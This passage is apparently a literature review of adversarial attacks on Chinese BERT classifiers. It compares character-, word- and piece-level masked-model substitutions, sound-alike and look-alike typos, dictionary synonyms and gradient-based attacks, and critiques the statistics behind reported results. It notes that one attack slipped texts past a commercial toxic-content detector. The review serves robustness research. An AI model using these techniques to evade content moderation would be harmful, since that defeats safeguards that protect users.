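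*Chinese BERT Attack Method Based on Masked Language Model* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) presents Chinese BERT Tricker, an attack designed specifically for Chinese BERT. The attack scores the importance of individual characters, which are the target's tokens, but replaces whole words, using two types of strategy based on a masked language model. A character's score can locate the sensitive part of a long word more precisely than a score for the whole word.

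But a character's score can be a poor guide to the word's importance. If an attack hides the first character of 没问题 ("no problem"), the remaining characters mean "problem", and a sentiment classifier may react more to that new word than to the loss of the old one. The target may also still recognise 便宜 ("cheap") with either character hidden, so both characters could get low scores even if the word decides the label.

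## Do larger units make Chinese attacks more fluent, and at what cost?

Larger units probably make Chinese attacks slightly more fluent, and they seem to reduce the success rate only slightly. In 2020 Li, Shao and colleagues compared attacks that replace characters, words and pieces in Chinese texts. Judges found the piece-level versions slightly more fluent on all four datasets, and the piece-level attack fooled the classifier slightly less often. But the three attacks also differed in their generators, how many candidates they could try and how much text each edit changed, so it is hard to say how much of either difference comes from the unit.

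Larger units might help for several reasons. A model that builds a word one character at a time can carry a mistake from the first step into the second, and single characters are more ambiguous than words. The MixAttacker paper gives both reasons for choosing WoBERT. *Adaptive Immune-based Sound-Shape Code Substitution for Adversarial Chinese Text Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adds that changing characters easily produces misspelled words, in Chinese as in English.

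A single-character edit can still read well if the result is recognisable as a word. *SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) used a list of similar-sounding characters to change 什么 ("what") to 甚么, a common misspelling that sounds the same, and a classifier then labelled an education headline as entertainment news. A masked language model that predicts characters does not use such a list and may propose a character that forms no word with its neighbours.

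### Characters, words and pieces on four datasets

Li, Shao and colleagues drew 200 texts at random from each dataset and attacked a standard Chinese BERT that they had fine-tuned for the task. The character attack took its candidates from the original Chinese BERT, and the piece attack took them from the team's own piece-level model. Both kept the top 12 candidates for each position (K = 12). The word attack split the text into words with Jieba and looked up similar words in a table of fixed embeddings, as TextFooler does.

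In the human evaluation, judges saw a mix of original and altered texts. They said whether the label given to each text was correct and rated its fluency from 1 to 5. Each group of three figures in the table below gives the results for characters, words and pieces, in that order. The success rates are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Dataset | Accuracy before attack | Attacked accuracy | Success rate | Units changed | Judges accept label | Fluency |
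|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IflyTek (119 categories) | 60.0% | 9.0% / 10.0% / 11.0% | 85% / 83% / 82% | 2.7% / 2.5% / 2.7% | 90% / 92% / 94% | 4.2 / 4.3 / 4.5 |
| Weibo posts (8 emotions) | 92.0% | 27.0% / 30.0% / 35.0% | 71% / 67% / 62% | 9.1% / 8.7% / 10.2% | 88% / 89% / 90% | 4.0 / 4.0 / 4.2 |
| Sogou (12 genres) | 93.5% | 15.0% / 16.0% / 18.5% | 84% / 83% / 80% | 3.2% / 3.0% / 4.4% | 90% / 91% / 93% | 3.8 / 3.9 / 4.2 |
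| Court records (34 types) | 93.0% | 10.0% / 11.0% / 12.0% | 89% / 88% / 87% | 2.8% / 2.7% / 4.2% | 94% / 95% / 97% | 4.5 / 4.6 / 4.8 |

In every case, attacks using characters fool the classifier most often and those using pieces least often, but readers give the best ratings to those using pieces. The differences are small. On court records, two percentage points of accuracy is four texts out of 200.

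Some of the attacks' successes are not real ones, because the altered text no longer fits its original label. A rough way to allow for this is to multiply the success rate by the share of texts whose label the judges accepted:

valid share ≈ success rate × label acceptance

| Dataset | Characters | Words | Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| IflyTek | 76.5% | 76.7% | 76.8% |
| Weibo posts | 62.2% | 60.0% | 55.8% |
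| Sogou | 75.6% | 75.4% | 74.6% |
| Court records | 83.9% | 83.8% | 84.5% |

The three attacks now score within about a point of each other on all four datasets except Weibo, where the character attack keeps a clear lead. The calculation assumes that the judges' acceptance rate holds for successful attacks in general, which is uncertain, but it suggests that the piece-level attack loses very little outside Weibo.

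### How much could be chance?

With 200 texts, an attacked accuracy of 35% has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, from √(0.35 × 0.65 / 200). The largest gap between characters and pieces is eight points, on Weibo. If the two attacks had used separate samples, that gap would have a standard error of 4.6 points, and a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in 12.

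The attacks seem to have used the same 200 posts, which makes the comparison more precise. Let b be the number of posts that the classifier still labels correctly only under the piece attack, and c the number that it still labels correctly only under the character attack. Eight points is 16 posts, so b − c = 16, and the usual test for paired results gives

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 16 / √(b + c)

This exceeds the conventional threshold of 1.96 if the two attacks had different outcomes on at most 66 posts. If success in one attack were independent of success in the other, they would differ on about 83. The true number is probably lower, because posts that resist one attack are likely to resist the other, so the gap on Weibo may well be real. Li, Shao and colleagues publish only the totals, so readers can't check this from the paper.

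The gaps on the other three datasets are four, seven and four texts, each too small to mean much on its own. Over all four datasets, the classifier labelled 153 of 800 texts correctly after the piece attack and 122 after the character attack, a difference of 3.9 points with a standard error of about 1.8 even if the samples were separate. Larger units therefore probably made the attack somewhat less successful in this experiment, although just over half the difference comes from Weibo.

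The fluency ratings are harder to assess because the paper does not give the number of judges or the spread of their scores. The piece-level texts score 0.2 to 0.4 points higher than the character-level texts. If individual scores have a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of the difference would be 0.14 with 100 rated texts per attack and 0.28 with 25. A difference of 0.3 would be fairly convincing with 100 texts but could easily be due to chance with 25. The piece-level texts score higher on all four datasets, which strengthens the evidence, but if the same few people rated all four, a shared preference could also produce that pattern.

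The ratings of the original texts are also missing, although the judges saw some of those texts. Without them, we can't tell whether a fluency of 4.2 on Sogou is almost as good as the originals or noticeably worse. The effect on the labels is unclear for the same reason. The piece attack invalidated 6% of the IflyTek labels if judges accepted all the original ones, but none if they accepted only 94% of the originals, which is plausible with 119 overlapping categories.

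### What else changed with the unit

The word attack is a poor middle step between the character and piece attacks because its fixed embeddings ignore context. The gap between the word and piece attacks therefore reflects both the change of unit and the use of context. Li, Shao and colleagues also don't mention counter-fitting the embeddings to separate antonyms from synonyms.

The word attack's fluency scores match or slightly exceed the character attack's on every dataset, even though the character generator uses the whole sentence as context and the word table does not. If the unit made no difference, one would expect the character attack to read better, so this is perhaps the best hint in the experiment that the unit matters. But the scores never differ by more than 0.1, and the word attack also requires a minimum similarity for its candidates, which the character attack does not.

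The "units changed" column does not compare like with like either. Take a text of 100 characters and suppose that its pieces average 1.6 characters, about the same as the words in the Hong Kong reading material described earlier. It has about 62 pieces. At the rates for Weibo, the character attack makes about nine edits of one character each, while the piece attack makes about six. If each altered piece has two characters, those six edits cover nearly 13 characters. The piece attack then touches more of the text in fewer places, and readers may find a few changed words less disturbing than many changed characters, whichever model proposed them. (A two-character replacement can also keep one of the original characters, so the number that actually differ may be lower.)

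Fewer positions also mean fewer chances to succeed. With 12 candidates at each position, the 100-character text offers the character attack 1,200 single edits and the piece attack about 750. If each edit had an independent chance of 1 in 1,000 of changing the label, at least one would work in

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

of texts for characters, and in 1 − 0.999⁷⁵⁰ ≈ 53% for pieces. Real edits are far from independent, and the attack can combine them, so these percentages are not estimates of anything in the experiment. They do show that the character attack could win simply by having more attempts at the same K.

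The same K also yields different kinds of candidates in each vocabulary. Several of the pieces proposed for 今天 ("today") may be variants of one expression, whereas 12 proposed characters are all different, and many of them will change the word's meaning or produce something that isn't a word. Such edits are more likely to affect the classifier's output, and readers are more likely to dislike them.

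The two generators also differ in how they relate to the target. The target started from the same network as the character generator, and both read one character at a time, while the piece generator shares neither the target's origin nor its tokens. In English, Garg and Ramakrishnan suspected that a shared origin makes an attack weaker, though the evidence from CLARE was mixed. If they are right, an unrelated character generator would have beaten the pieces by more. Matching tokens could instead strengthen the character attack, since it can search for the exact inputs to which the target is sensitive. The piece generator may also write more natural Weibo posts because it was trained on text collected online, regardless of its vocabulary.

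### Fluent texts with different facts

In the court record mentioned earlier, the piece attack changed the text to describe an injury as serious, and the classifier's new label, drunk driving, was plainly wrong. A person asked only whether "intentional injury" was the correct label would say yes, so the text would count towards the 97% for court records. The change in severity would matter little for training a more robust classifier of offence types, but it might change the correct answer for a system that also had to predict the defendant's sentence.

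The example from IflyTek is less clearly a mistake by the classifier. The original text describes an app for followers of League of Legends, and its label is MOBA, the game's genre. The attack replaced "runes", a feature of the game, with "live-streams", and changed a phrase about high-quality information into one about high-quality live-streams. The classifier then chose "video". The app is still about the game, but its description now advertises live video in two places, so the new label is at least defensible. With 119 categories, two labels can easily suit the same text, and asking only whether the original label is correct would not reveal this.

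In a happy Weibo post, the writer is delighted that a friend "even" sang them two old songs. The attack replaced 竟然还 ("even") with 还可以 ("can also") and added a particle to 唱 ("sing"), making it 唱的. The classifier's label changed from happy to disgusted. The new label is probably wrong, because a long row of exclamations still shows that the writer is excited. But the sentence has lost the word that expressed surprise, and the added particle makes it awkward.

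Li, Shao and colleagues deliberately accept some of these changes. They say their attack can use irrelevant pieces as well as ones with a similar meaning, provided that the text stays fluent and keeps its label. That standard is reasonable for testing a topic classifier, but it is weaker than their claim that the altered texts preserve meaning. Neither the label question nor the fluency score tests that claim.

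### Candidate lists, success and quality

Li, Shao and colleagues found that the success rate of attacks in Chinese rises considerably with K, the length of the candidate list. They also expect a longer list to harm fluency and meaning, which they call intuitive, but they publish a curve only for success rate. They argue that success rate is not the most important measure, because allowing more candidates is enough to raise it, while natural text is harder to produce.

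English experiments also show success rising with K, but their results differ more on how much quality is lost. For BERT-Attack, Li, Ma and colleagues reported that sentence similarity fell by less than 2% as K grew, and took this to mean that the extra candidates were reasonable. But similarity scores barely change when a word is replaced with its antonym, so a small fall is weak evidence that meaning survives. *SSCAE* (2024), which introduces another BERT-based English attack, tested K = 10, 20, 35, 50 and 60 on six datasets. From 50 upward, success rose more slowly and meaning deteriorated faster. At 60, the extra success was insignificant and the loss of meaning considerable, but the attack's designers chose 60 as close to the best setting.

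A longer candidate list may stop helping sooner for Chinese characters than for English words, because few characters form a word with the visible characters beside them. A piece can replace the whole word, so more of its top 12 candidates may be usable, but nobody has published the quality of both the character and piece lists at several values of K.

Such curves would also test the argument about success rate. If a larger K raises the success rate but lowers quality, comparing attacks at K = 12 shows each at one arbitrary point. Lowering K might make the character attack as fluent as the piece attack, with a success rate just as high, and then the larger unit would have no advantage. If its fluency stayed low even with very short lists, the advantage of pieces would be real. Higher fluency and a lower success rate for pieces at a single K are consistent with both possibilities.

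Whether fluency should come first also depends on the purpose of the attack. A text that readers can't follow is not an adversarial example in the usual sense, and counting such texts makes a classifier look weaker than it is. But a developer who tests a spam filter only with elegant Chinese would miss weaknesses that a less careful attacker could exploit. The lower success rate on Weibo may matter little when the goal is natural training data, but a lot when the goal is to find as many failures as possible.

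### Later attacks that replace words

MixAttacker's published examples show that predicting whole words does not guarantee fluent text. In one, the original sentence is advice not to lose your good mood, whatever else you lose. WoBERT's version is ungrammatical because it puts 我 ("I") after 都, which has to follow the subject. Back-translation repairs the grammar but turns the advice into a statement about the writer: "Whatever I lose, I don't want to lose my good mood". The classifier changes its label from no emotion to liking, as a reader might.

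This mistake and the misplaced "too" in the earlier hotel review both involve an inserted word. The attack favours insertions that push the classifier towards a wrong answer, and some of these are bad Chinese. With larger units, fewer words are assembled from separate pieces, but this doesn't help an inserted word fit with the words around it.

Some of MixAttacker's successes come from its initial back-translation alone. All three published examples are hotel reviews with mixed opinions. One is labeled positive, although it says that the service deserves three stars and the breakfast at most two, and that the hotel is far worse value than other Holiday Inns. After back-translation, the classifier labels it negative, which is arguably the better answer. Such cases count as successes but don't show how good WoBERT's suggestions are, and this one doesn't show a classifier failure either.

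Chinese BERT Tricker is closer to an ordinary replacement attack, but it also combines two units by scoring characters and replacing words. Zhang, Ye and colleagues report that it lowered the accuracy of Chinese BERT to less than 40% on two datasets and outperformed the other attacks they tested on several measures. If the classifier started at 93%, as it did on the court records in the earlier experiment, the attack's success rate would be above 57%. The piece-level attack left accuracy at 35% or less on all four of its datasets, but this does not show that it is stronger, because a dataset with subtler categories or a looser rule on candidates can easily change accuracy under attack by more than the difference between these results.

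Neither attack provides much evidence about the effect of unit size. Both add steps of their own, such as back-translation or a new way to rank characters, so a word-level method's advantage over other methods doesn't show that predicting words is the reason for it.

### An experiment that would isolate the unit

The 2020 comparison changed both how much text the attack replaces and how much the generator predicts in one step. A better experiment would vary them separately.

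| | Attack replaces one character | Attack replaces a whole word |
|---|---|---|
| Generator predicts characters | Character attack from 2020 | Character model fills the word one character at a time |
| Generator predicts pieces | Piece model limited to one-character pieces | Piece model proposes a complete replacement |

If both attacks in the right-hand column produced equally fluent text, the benefit would come from replacing whole words, and an existing character model would be enough. If the piece model's text were still more fluent, predicting larger units would also improve fluency. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to train both generators on the same text for the same time, with the same network apart from the vocabulary. The piece model would still be larger because it needs a larger table of token vectors, but a second character model with extra layers could show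 whether the additional size matters.

In the right-hand column, both generators should attack the same words in the same texts, so that neither gets more positions. Each attack should run at several values of K, with the same limits on queries to the target and characters changed. Plotting attack success against human fluency ratings would show whether one generator succeeds more often at equal fluency. The targets should include a classifier that reads characters, one that reads larger tokens and one that shares no parameters with either generator.

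The sample would have to be larger than 200 texts. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of four percentage points in attacked accuracy requires about 1,400 texts per attack if each attack uses different texts, and fewer if they all use the same ones. Judges should also rate the originals without knowing which texts are altered. For tasks with few categories, they could choose the label themselves instead of approving the one they are given. Asking them separately whether any facts had changed would catch the serious injury in the court record.

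## How do masked-model candidates compare with sound-alike, look-alike and dictionary replacements in Chinese?

Candidates from a masked language model make fairly fluent Chinese, but they are not clearly more successful than simpler replacements. They are also more likely to change the correct label than characters that sound or look like the original. The most direct evidence comes from Liu, Cai and Qi (2023), who attacked Chinese reviews and news with each source separately and then with all of them together. In their tests, the masked model did better with readers than a Chinese dictionary. In English, by contrast, synonym attacks often kept the label and the meaning better than attacks that use BERT.

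### Sounds, shapes and meaning units

Chinese has far more characters than syllables, so many characters share a pronunciation. Pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese sounds in Latin letters, makes these sound-alikes easy to list. For a sound-alike, Liu, Cai and Qi choose at random among the characters with the same pinyin. For a look-alike, they choose among characters that share some components. People make both kinds of substitution by mistake when they write Chinese.

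HowNet is a dictionary that describes each word as a combination of basic units of meaning, called sememes. According to *Incorporating Chinese Characters of Words for Lexical Sememe Prediction* (2018), linguists used about 2,000 sememes to describe more than 100,000 words and phrases. The entry for 铁匠 ("ironsmith") has the sememe "human", modified by "occupation", "metal" and "industrial". A program can measure how similar two words are by comparing their sememes, and Liu, Cai and Qi take the five most similar words as candidates. Similar words are not always synonyms. For example, "carpenter" would probably share most of its sememes with "ironsmith" and differ mainly in the material.

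The invented example below shows what each source might do to 房间很干净 ("the room is very clean").

| Source | Altered text | What a reader would understand |
|---|---|---|
| Sound-alike | 房间很甘净 | "Clean", with a typing mistake: 甘 ("sweet") sounds like 干 |
| Look-alike | 房间很千净 | "Clean", with a mistake: 千 ("thousand") looks like 干 |
| HowNet | 房间很纯净 | "The room is very pure", an odd thing to write about a room |
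| Masked model | 房间很小 | "The room is very small", a normal sentence with a different meaning |

### Success on reviews and news

Liu, Cai and Qi ran each attack on 500 texts per dataset and skipped those that the target model already misclassified. They used Jieba to split the texts into words and XLM-RoBERTa as the masked model to generate replacement words. The targets were a BERT classifier for online shopping reviews (89.8% accuracy) and a RoBERTa classifier for news articles from the Chinanews dataset (89.7% accuracy).

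The paper calls the news task entailment, another name for natural language inference, but the labels are topics such as sport, health and Taiwan politics, so the results are about topic classification.

In the table, "filter" means their minimum sentence similarity of 0.9. The shares of changed words are for the attacks with the filter.

| Candidates | Reviews: success with / without filter | Reviews: words changed | News: success with / without filter | News: words changed |
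|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked model | 48.0% / 53.7% | 28.7% | 75.8% / 75.4% | 40.9% |
| HowNet | 56.5% / 81.2% | 28.0% | 75.0% / 74.9% | 36.6% |
| Sound-alikes | 49.6% / 74.1% | 38.2% | 86.2% / 86.2% | 49.6% |
| Look-alikes | 31.0% / 43.2% | 36.6% | 59.8% / 60.2% | 46.6% |
| All four | 87.5% / 96.0% | 31.7% | 98.0% / 98.2% | 38.7% |

Each of these attacks altered more than a quarter of the text, while BERT-Attack altered at most about 15% of the words in its English classification tests.

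Liu, Cai and Qi conclude that sound-alikes and HowNet succeed significantly more often than the masked model and look-alikes. This holds for reviews without the filter. With the filter, sound-alikes lead the masked model by only 1.5 points on reviews. About 450 reviews were open to attack, so the gap between two attacks has a standard error of roughly 3.3 points, and this lead could easily be chance. HowNet's lead of 8.5 points is more convincing, but on news HowNet and the masked model succeed about equally often. Only look-alikes are weaker than the masked model on both datasets.

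The filter lowers the masked model's score on reviews by 5.6 points, but it lowers the scores of HowNet and sound-alikes by almost 25 points each. It probably removes many poor synonyms from HowNet's candidates, but it may be removing good sound-alikes, because the similarity model compares written characters and has no direct information about how they sound. A reader who sees 甘净 knows that the writer meant "clean", but the similarity model may treat it as a change in content. The masked model's near tie with sound-alikes on reviews may therefore be partly due to a filter that suits its candidates better.

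The filter makes little difference on news, perhaps because many short texts bypassed it. The news and review datasets also have different target models, so the higher success rates on news do not show that news is easier to attack.

Using all four sources raises the success rate on reviews to 87.5%. The combined attack tries candidates from every source for a word before moving on to the next word, so it has many more chances than any single attack. For comparison, suppose an attacker simply ran the four separate attacks in turn and stopped when one worked. If their failures were independent, the success rate would be

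1 − (1 − 0.565)(1 − 0.480)(1 − 0.496)(1 − 0.310) ≈ 92%

The combined attack falls a little short of this, even though it can mix several kinds of change in one text. Its high figure can therefore be explained without any special benefit from mixing. Since the best single source reached only 56.5%, the combined figure suggests that the sources fool the classifier on rather different texts.

### Readers preferred sound-alikes

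Four volunteers rated 30 altered texts from each attack on each dataset, all made with the filter. They scored each text from 1 to 5 for fluency and for how well it still fitted its original label, which the paper calls semantic consistency.

| Candidates | Reviews: label / fluency | News: label / fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Masked model | 3.41 / 3.70 | 3.20 / 3.90 |
| HowNet | 2.94 / 2.69 | 3.10 / 3.07 |
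| Sound-alikes | 4.44 / 4.31 | 4.43 / 3.57 |
| Look-alikes | 3.75 / 3.31 | 3.90 / 3.73 |
| All four | 3.13 / 2.94 | 2.97 / 3.43 |

On reviews, sound-alikes scored highest for both fluency and keeping the label, although that attack changed more words than the masked model did. On news, the masked model's texts were the most fluent, but they kept the label much less well than texts with sound-alikes or look-alikes.

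The masked model's fluency lead on news is uncertain because there are only 30 texts per attack. If the texts' scores have a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.26. The masked model leads look-alikes by 0.17 and sound-alikes by 0.33, so either lead could be chance. It trails by more than a point on the label, which is much too large a gap to be chance.

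The combined attack's fluency score on news is also doubtful for another reason. Liu, Cai and Qi report how much each attack lowers fluency, apparently relative to the original texts. Adding the combined attack's drop of 2.53 to its score of 3.43 gives the originals a score of 5.96 on a scale that ends at 5, so at least one of the two numbers is wrong.

HowNet may have scored poorly because successful attacks use the worst of its five candidates more often than the best. Liu, Cai and Qi found many words in the altered texts that did not suit their context. Common synonyms usually don't change a target model's label, so the attack has to move on to more distant words. This happens with any source, but it does more damage with HowNet because even its top five candidates include words that merely belong to the same area of meaning. The English synonym attacks had better candidates from counter-fitted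 embeddings and WordNet.

The same selection may explain why the combined attack scores so low on the label. The attack picks the candidate that hurts the prediction most, and a word that changes the meaning often hurts it more than a typo that leaves the meaning intact. Liu, Cai and Qi suspect that the HowNet replacements cause the low score.

The masked model's weakness is instead that its replacement can change a sentence's meaning and still leave normal Chinese, as in the earlier hotel review about Wi-Fi. The reader then has no sign that a word has changed. With a sound-alike, the reader notices the wrong character, works out the intended word and recovers the original meaning. Good fluency can therefore make a masked-model replacement more misleading than a sound-alike.

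### Why a typo fools the classifier but not the reader

Most people type Chinese by entering pinyin and choosing a character from a list, and they often choose the wrong one. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Generation of Adversarial Readable Chinese Texts*, argue that native speakers are therefore used to understanding text despite these sound-alike mistakes. They argue that readers can also understand text with look-alikes, because they recognise a character's general shape and can use the neighbouring characters to guess the right one. Some people also type with Wubi, which is based on the components of characters and produces look-alike mistakes.

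A standard Chinese BERT has no such help, because it learns each character's vector from the texts in which the character appears. 干 and 甘 appear in different contexts, and the input contains no information about their shared pronunciation. Unless the training texts often include 甘净 as a misspelling of 干净, the model is unlikely to connect it with "clean".

Replacements do the most damage when one character decides the label. Liu, Cai and Qi found that replacing 不 ("not") with a sound-alike or look-alike often changed a review's label from negative to positive. On news, their attacks worked best on topics tied to a place, such as Hong Kong and Macau politics, when they altered the name of the country or region. Readers restore the "not" or the place name almost automatically, but the classifier loses the main evidence for its label.

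Sound-alike replacement can also go wrong when a character has more than one pronunciation, because the program may choose the wrong one. The second character of 银行 ("bank") is pronounced *háng* in this word but *xíng* in many others. A program that used *xíng* might write 银形, which no longer sounds like "bank", and a reader might not recover the word. If the classifier then made an error, the attack would count as a success even though the text had become unclear. In *Character-level Adversarial Samples Generation Approach for Chinese Text Classification* (2023), Zhang, Wu and colleagues argue that ordinary sound-alike replacement changes texts too much. They compile a dictionary of characters with several pronunciations and build their attack around those characters.

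A sound-alike may also add a meaning of its own. In one of Liu, Cai and Qi's news examples, a character meaning "win" replaced part of the word "should", and the classifier changed the text's label to sport. A reader would probably still recognise "should", but the new character both removed a familiar word and gave the classifier evidence for the wrong topic.

Automatic fluency measures are unreliable for judging sound-alike and look-alike replacements. Wang, Xu and colleagues, who developed SemAttack, point out that people usually find such typos acceptable, but that the typos can greatly worsen scores from models such as GPT-2 and BERT. A comparison by perplexity would therefore favour masked-model candidates even where readers prefer a typo.

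### Characters chosen by gradient

An attacker with full access to the target model can work without a list of candidates. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Chinese BERT Classifiers* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced AdvChar, a white-box attack that can replace a character with any other in BERT's vocabulary. It uses the gradient, which shows how a small change in each number of the input would change the model's output.

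BERT represents character i as a vector eᵢ. AdvChar adds a small shift dᵢ to this vector and then looks for the character v whose own vector m_v is closest to the result:

x′ᵢ = arg min over v of ‖eᵢ + dᵢ − m_v‖

If the shift is small enough, the closest character is still the original and the text does not change there. To find useful shifts, AdvChar minimises

‖d‖ + c × max( f_y(x′) − max over j ≠ y of f_j(x′), −κ )

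f_j is the model's score for label j, y is the correct label, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The first term keeps the shifts small, so few characters change. The second falls as a wrong label's score rises relative to the correct label's, and stops falling when the wrong label leads by κ. AdvChar repeats this for up to 100 steps.

The attack lowered BERT's accuracy from 91.8% to 0% on 1,000 news headlines in 14 categories, changing an average of 1.6 to 1.7 characters per headline. On descriptions of financial accounts on the messaging service WeChat, which average 94 characters, it lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 0% by changing as few as 2.6 characters on average.

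Replacing two random characters in each headline changed only 4.0% of the predictions, and replacing three in each account description changed only 0.6%. Chinese BERT can therefore tolerate many random errors, but not errors that an attacker chooses using the model's gradient.

These success rates are not comparable with the masked model's 48.0% on reviews, because the masked-model attack could only read the target's output. AdvChar is much less effective when the attacker has no access to the target. Wang, Li and colleagues altered texts using one BERT classifier and tested them on another, trained separately, which still labelled 56.9% of the headlines correctly. The altered texts transferred better when the attack had pushed them towards one chosen wrong category, with accuracy of 49.1% on headlines and 14.3% on account descriptions.

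AdvChar's replacements need not sound, look or mean the same as the originals. In a headline about robbers who killed a shop's female owner, the attack changed 女 ("female") to 庾, a surname pronounced *yǔ*. The headline now gives the owner's surname as Yu and no longer mentions that the owner was a woman. A reader would still choose society news, but the classifier labels it as entertainment news. In the training data, the surname appeared only in entertainment news, because it belongs to a celebrity. Wang, Li and colleagues describe the nearest characters in BERT's vector space as close in meaning, which hardly fits this pair.

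Ten native speakers chose between two labels for 50 original and 50 altered account descriptions. They chose correctly 84% of the time for the originals and 80% for the altered texts. The wrong option was a random label for the originals, but for the altered texts it was the label the classifier had wrongly chosen. That label was probably more tempting, so the four-point drop may exaggerate how much the changes hurt readers' understanding. But guessing would give 50%, and readers may not need every detail of a description to choose the right label.

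SemAttack, from 2022, keeps this kind of search but restricts it to lists of suitable replacements, which in Chinese are sound-alikes and look-alikes, WordNet synonyms, and tokens with similar BERT vectors. For the last list, Wang, Xu and colleagues take up to 100 Wikipedia sentences for each common token and store BERT's vector for the token in every sentence. SemAttack then selects the tokens whose stored vectors are closest to the vector of the original token in the attacked text, so the same character can have different candidates in different sentences. Like masked prediction, this method uses context, but it selects tokens that resemble the original rather than tokens that are likely to fill a gap.

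The table gives success rates against Chinese BERT, with full access first and for texts transferred from another model second.

| Candidates | News | WeChat accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Sound-alikes and look-alikes | 96.6% / 52.3% | 86.0% / 49.4% |
| WordNet synonyms | 15.6% / 8.4% | 32.8% / 19.5% |
| Neighbours in BERT's vectors | 95.0% / 55.9% | 96.8% / 51.8% |
| All three | 99.0% / 58.6% | 98.7% / 54.5% |

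In SemAttack's results, typos do about as well as context-based candidates, while dictionary synonyms do badly. In Liu, Cai and Qi's study, however, the dictionary attack was among the stronger attacks on reviews. It took five words from HowNet for each position, whether or not they were true synonyms, whereas SemAttack used only words that WordNet groups as synonyms and that had the most common part of speech. WordNet may also have had few entries for the single characters that Chinese BERT reads. A dictionary attack's success rate therefore depends heavily on how strictly the attacker filters the candidate words.

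People chose the correct one of two labels for 93.7% of SemAttack's altered Chinese news texts, compared with 94.0% of the originals. The altered texts used replacements from all three lists together, so we can't tell from this result which kind of replacement readers handled best.

Wang, Xu and colleagues did not compare SemAttack with BERT-Attack in Chinese. They argued that BERT-Attack and TextFooler could not work in Chinese because the necessary tools, such as stop-word lists and part-of-speech checkers, were missing, but Li, Shao and colleagues had already run a close relative of BERT-Attack on Chinese in 2020.

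### Attacks that combine several sources

Later Chinese attacks tend to mix several kinds of replacement, and many leave out the masked model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues' Argot attack uses synonyms, sound-alikes and look-alikes, and can also reorder characters or split a character into its components, as when 好 ("good") becomes 女子. In their comparison, sound-alikes, look-alikes and reordering were among the most effective. When 25 native speakers assessed 50 of the altered texts, 84% found them readable and 91% could identify the original label. Argot also got texts past a Chinese security company's toxic-content detector, so these replacements can work outside the laboratory.

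*Chinese adversarial example generation method based on multi-disturbance strategy* (Wang, Zhu and Lin, 2025) uses a similar mixture and adds characters that sound alike only in certain regions. The attack beat the comparison methods by up to 36.9 percentage points.

*Multimodal adversarial example generation method for Chinese text classification* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents CMAttack, which uses masked language modelling both to choose which positions to attack and to generate replacement candidates. It also takes candidates from dictionaries and from a neural network that compares the shapes of characters. It sometimes adds Latin letters to a sound-alike as a hint for the reader. For example, it changes 不 (*bù*) in 不合理 ("unreasonable") to 步u, where 步 ("step") has the same sound and "u" repeats the end of the syllable.

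The researchers tested CMAttack on four datasets and also reran Liu, Cai and Qi's combined attack. The table shows success rates against BERT.

| | Shopping reviews | Hotel reviews | Spam messages | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average words | 30 | 70 | 6 | 9 |
| CMAttack | 63.7% | 65.8% | 34.6% | 44.2% |
| Liu, Cai and Qi's combined attack | 59.1% | 62.3% | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Sound-alikes only | 34.1% | 41.0% | 13.0% | 17.4% |
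| Sound-alikes with added letters | 35.3% | 41.8% | 14.6% | 18.7% |

CMAttack was slightly less successful against RoBERTa than against BERT, with success rates from 33.2% on spam messages to 62.3% on hotel reviews. Its highest rate against BERT was 65.8%. It beat ZH-Deceiver, the next best method against BERT, by only 1.3 to 2.3 percentage points.

Liu, Cai and Qi's attack succeeded on 87.5% of shopping reviews in their own test, but on 59.1% in Wang, Liu and colleagues' rerun. The main reason is probably that it could change less of the text, as it altered 31.7% of the words in the original test and 17.5% in the rerun. In all the results that Wang, Liu and colleagues publish, the average share of words changed is below 20%, which suggests that they set a limit. Such a limit would let an attack change about one word in a six-word spam message, which would help explain the low success rates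 on short texts.

CMAttack's changes lowered readers' accuracy by no more than 2.4 points on any dataset. On shopping reviews, for instance, it fell from 95.2% to 94.0%. Fluency dropped from 4.7 to 4.2 on shopping reviews and from 4.8 to 4.0 on hotel reviews. The similarity filter lowered CMAttack's success rate by at most 0.4 points, far less than it did for the attacks in the 2023 study, but it reduced the share of changed text on hotel reviews from 18.5% to 15.0%.

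It is hard to tell how much the masked model contributes to these results. Using it to choose where to attack seems to help a little, since success was 1.8 to 3.5 points higher than with another ranking method. But Wang, Liu and colleagues did not publish a test that removes only the masked model's candidates, and both of their full examples show typos rather than those candidates. In a headline about a flu case in Hong Kong, 香港 ("Hong Kong") becomes 香缸ang and 确诊 ("confirmed") becomes 确珍, and BERT's label for the headline changes from politics to technology. A Chinese reader could recover both words from their sounds.

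A 2025 *Journal of Software* article by Zhang Yunting (张云婷) and colleagues covers a wider range of Chinese attacks and uses nine of them to measure ChatGPT's robustness. Its references include the English attacks BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE, and the Chinese attacks Argot and Chinese BERT Tricker, a masked-model attack that Zhang had published as first author a year earlier.

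## Do the findings hold in other languages?

Masked-model attacks also fool classifiers in Tibetan, Arabic, Bangla and several European languages, and many of the replacements change the meaning, as they do in Chinese. The findings on unit size hold less well. In Chinese, larger units seem to read slightly better, but in the one Tibetan comparison the smaller unit did better. In both Tibetan and Arabic, edits that exploit the script itself are competitive with masked-model replacements. Most of the attacked models are fine-tuned BERT-type classifiers, even in a 2026 study.

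### Tibetan syllables and words

Tibetan has 30 consonant letters and four vowel letters, which combine into syllables under strict spelling rules. A small mark called a *tsheg* separates each syllable from the next. A word has one or more syllables, and no mark shows where it ends. An attacker can therefore split the text into syllables at each tsheg but, as in Chinese, needs a segmentation program to find the words.

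*Multi-Granularity Tibetan Textual Adversarial Attack Method Based on Masked Language Model* (Cao, Qun and colleagues, 2024) introduced TSTricker, which has a syllable version and a word version. The syllable version takes its candidates from Tibetan-BERT, whose tokens are syllables and parts of syllables. The word version uses TiBERT, whose tokens include whole words. Both keep the 50 most probable candidates for each position.

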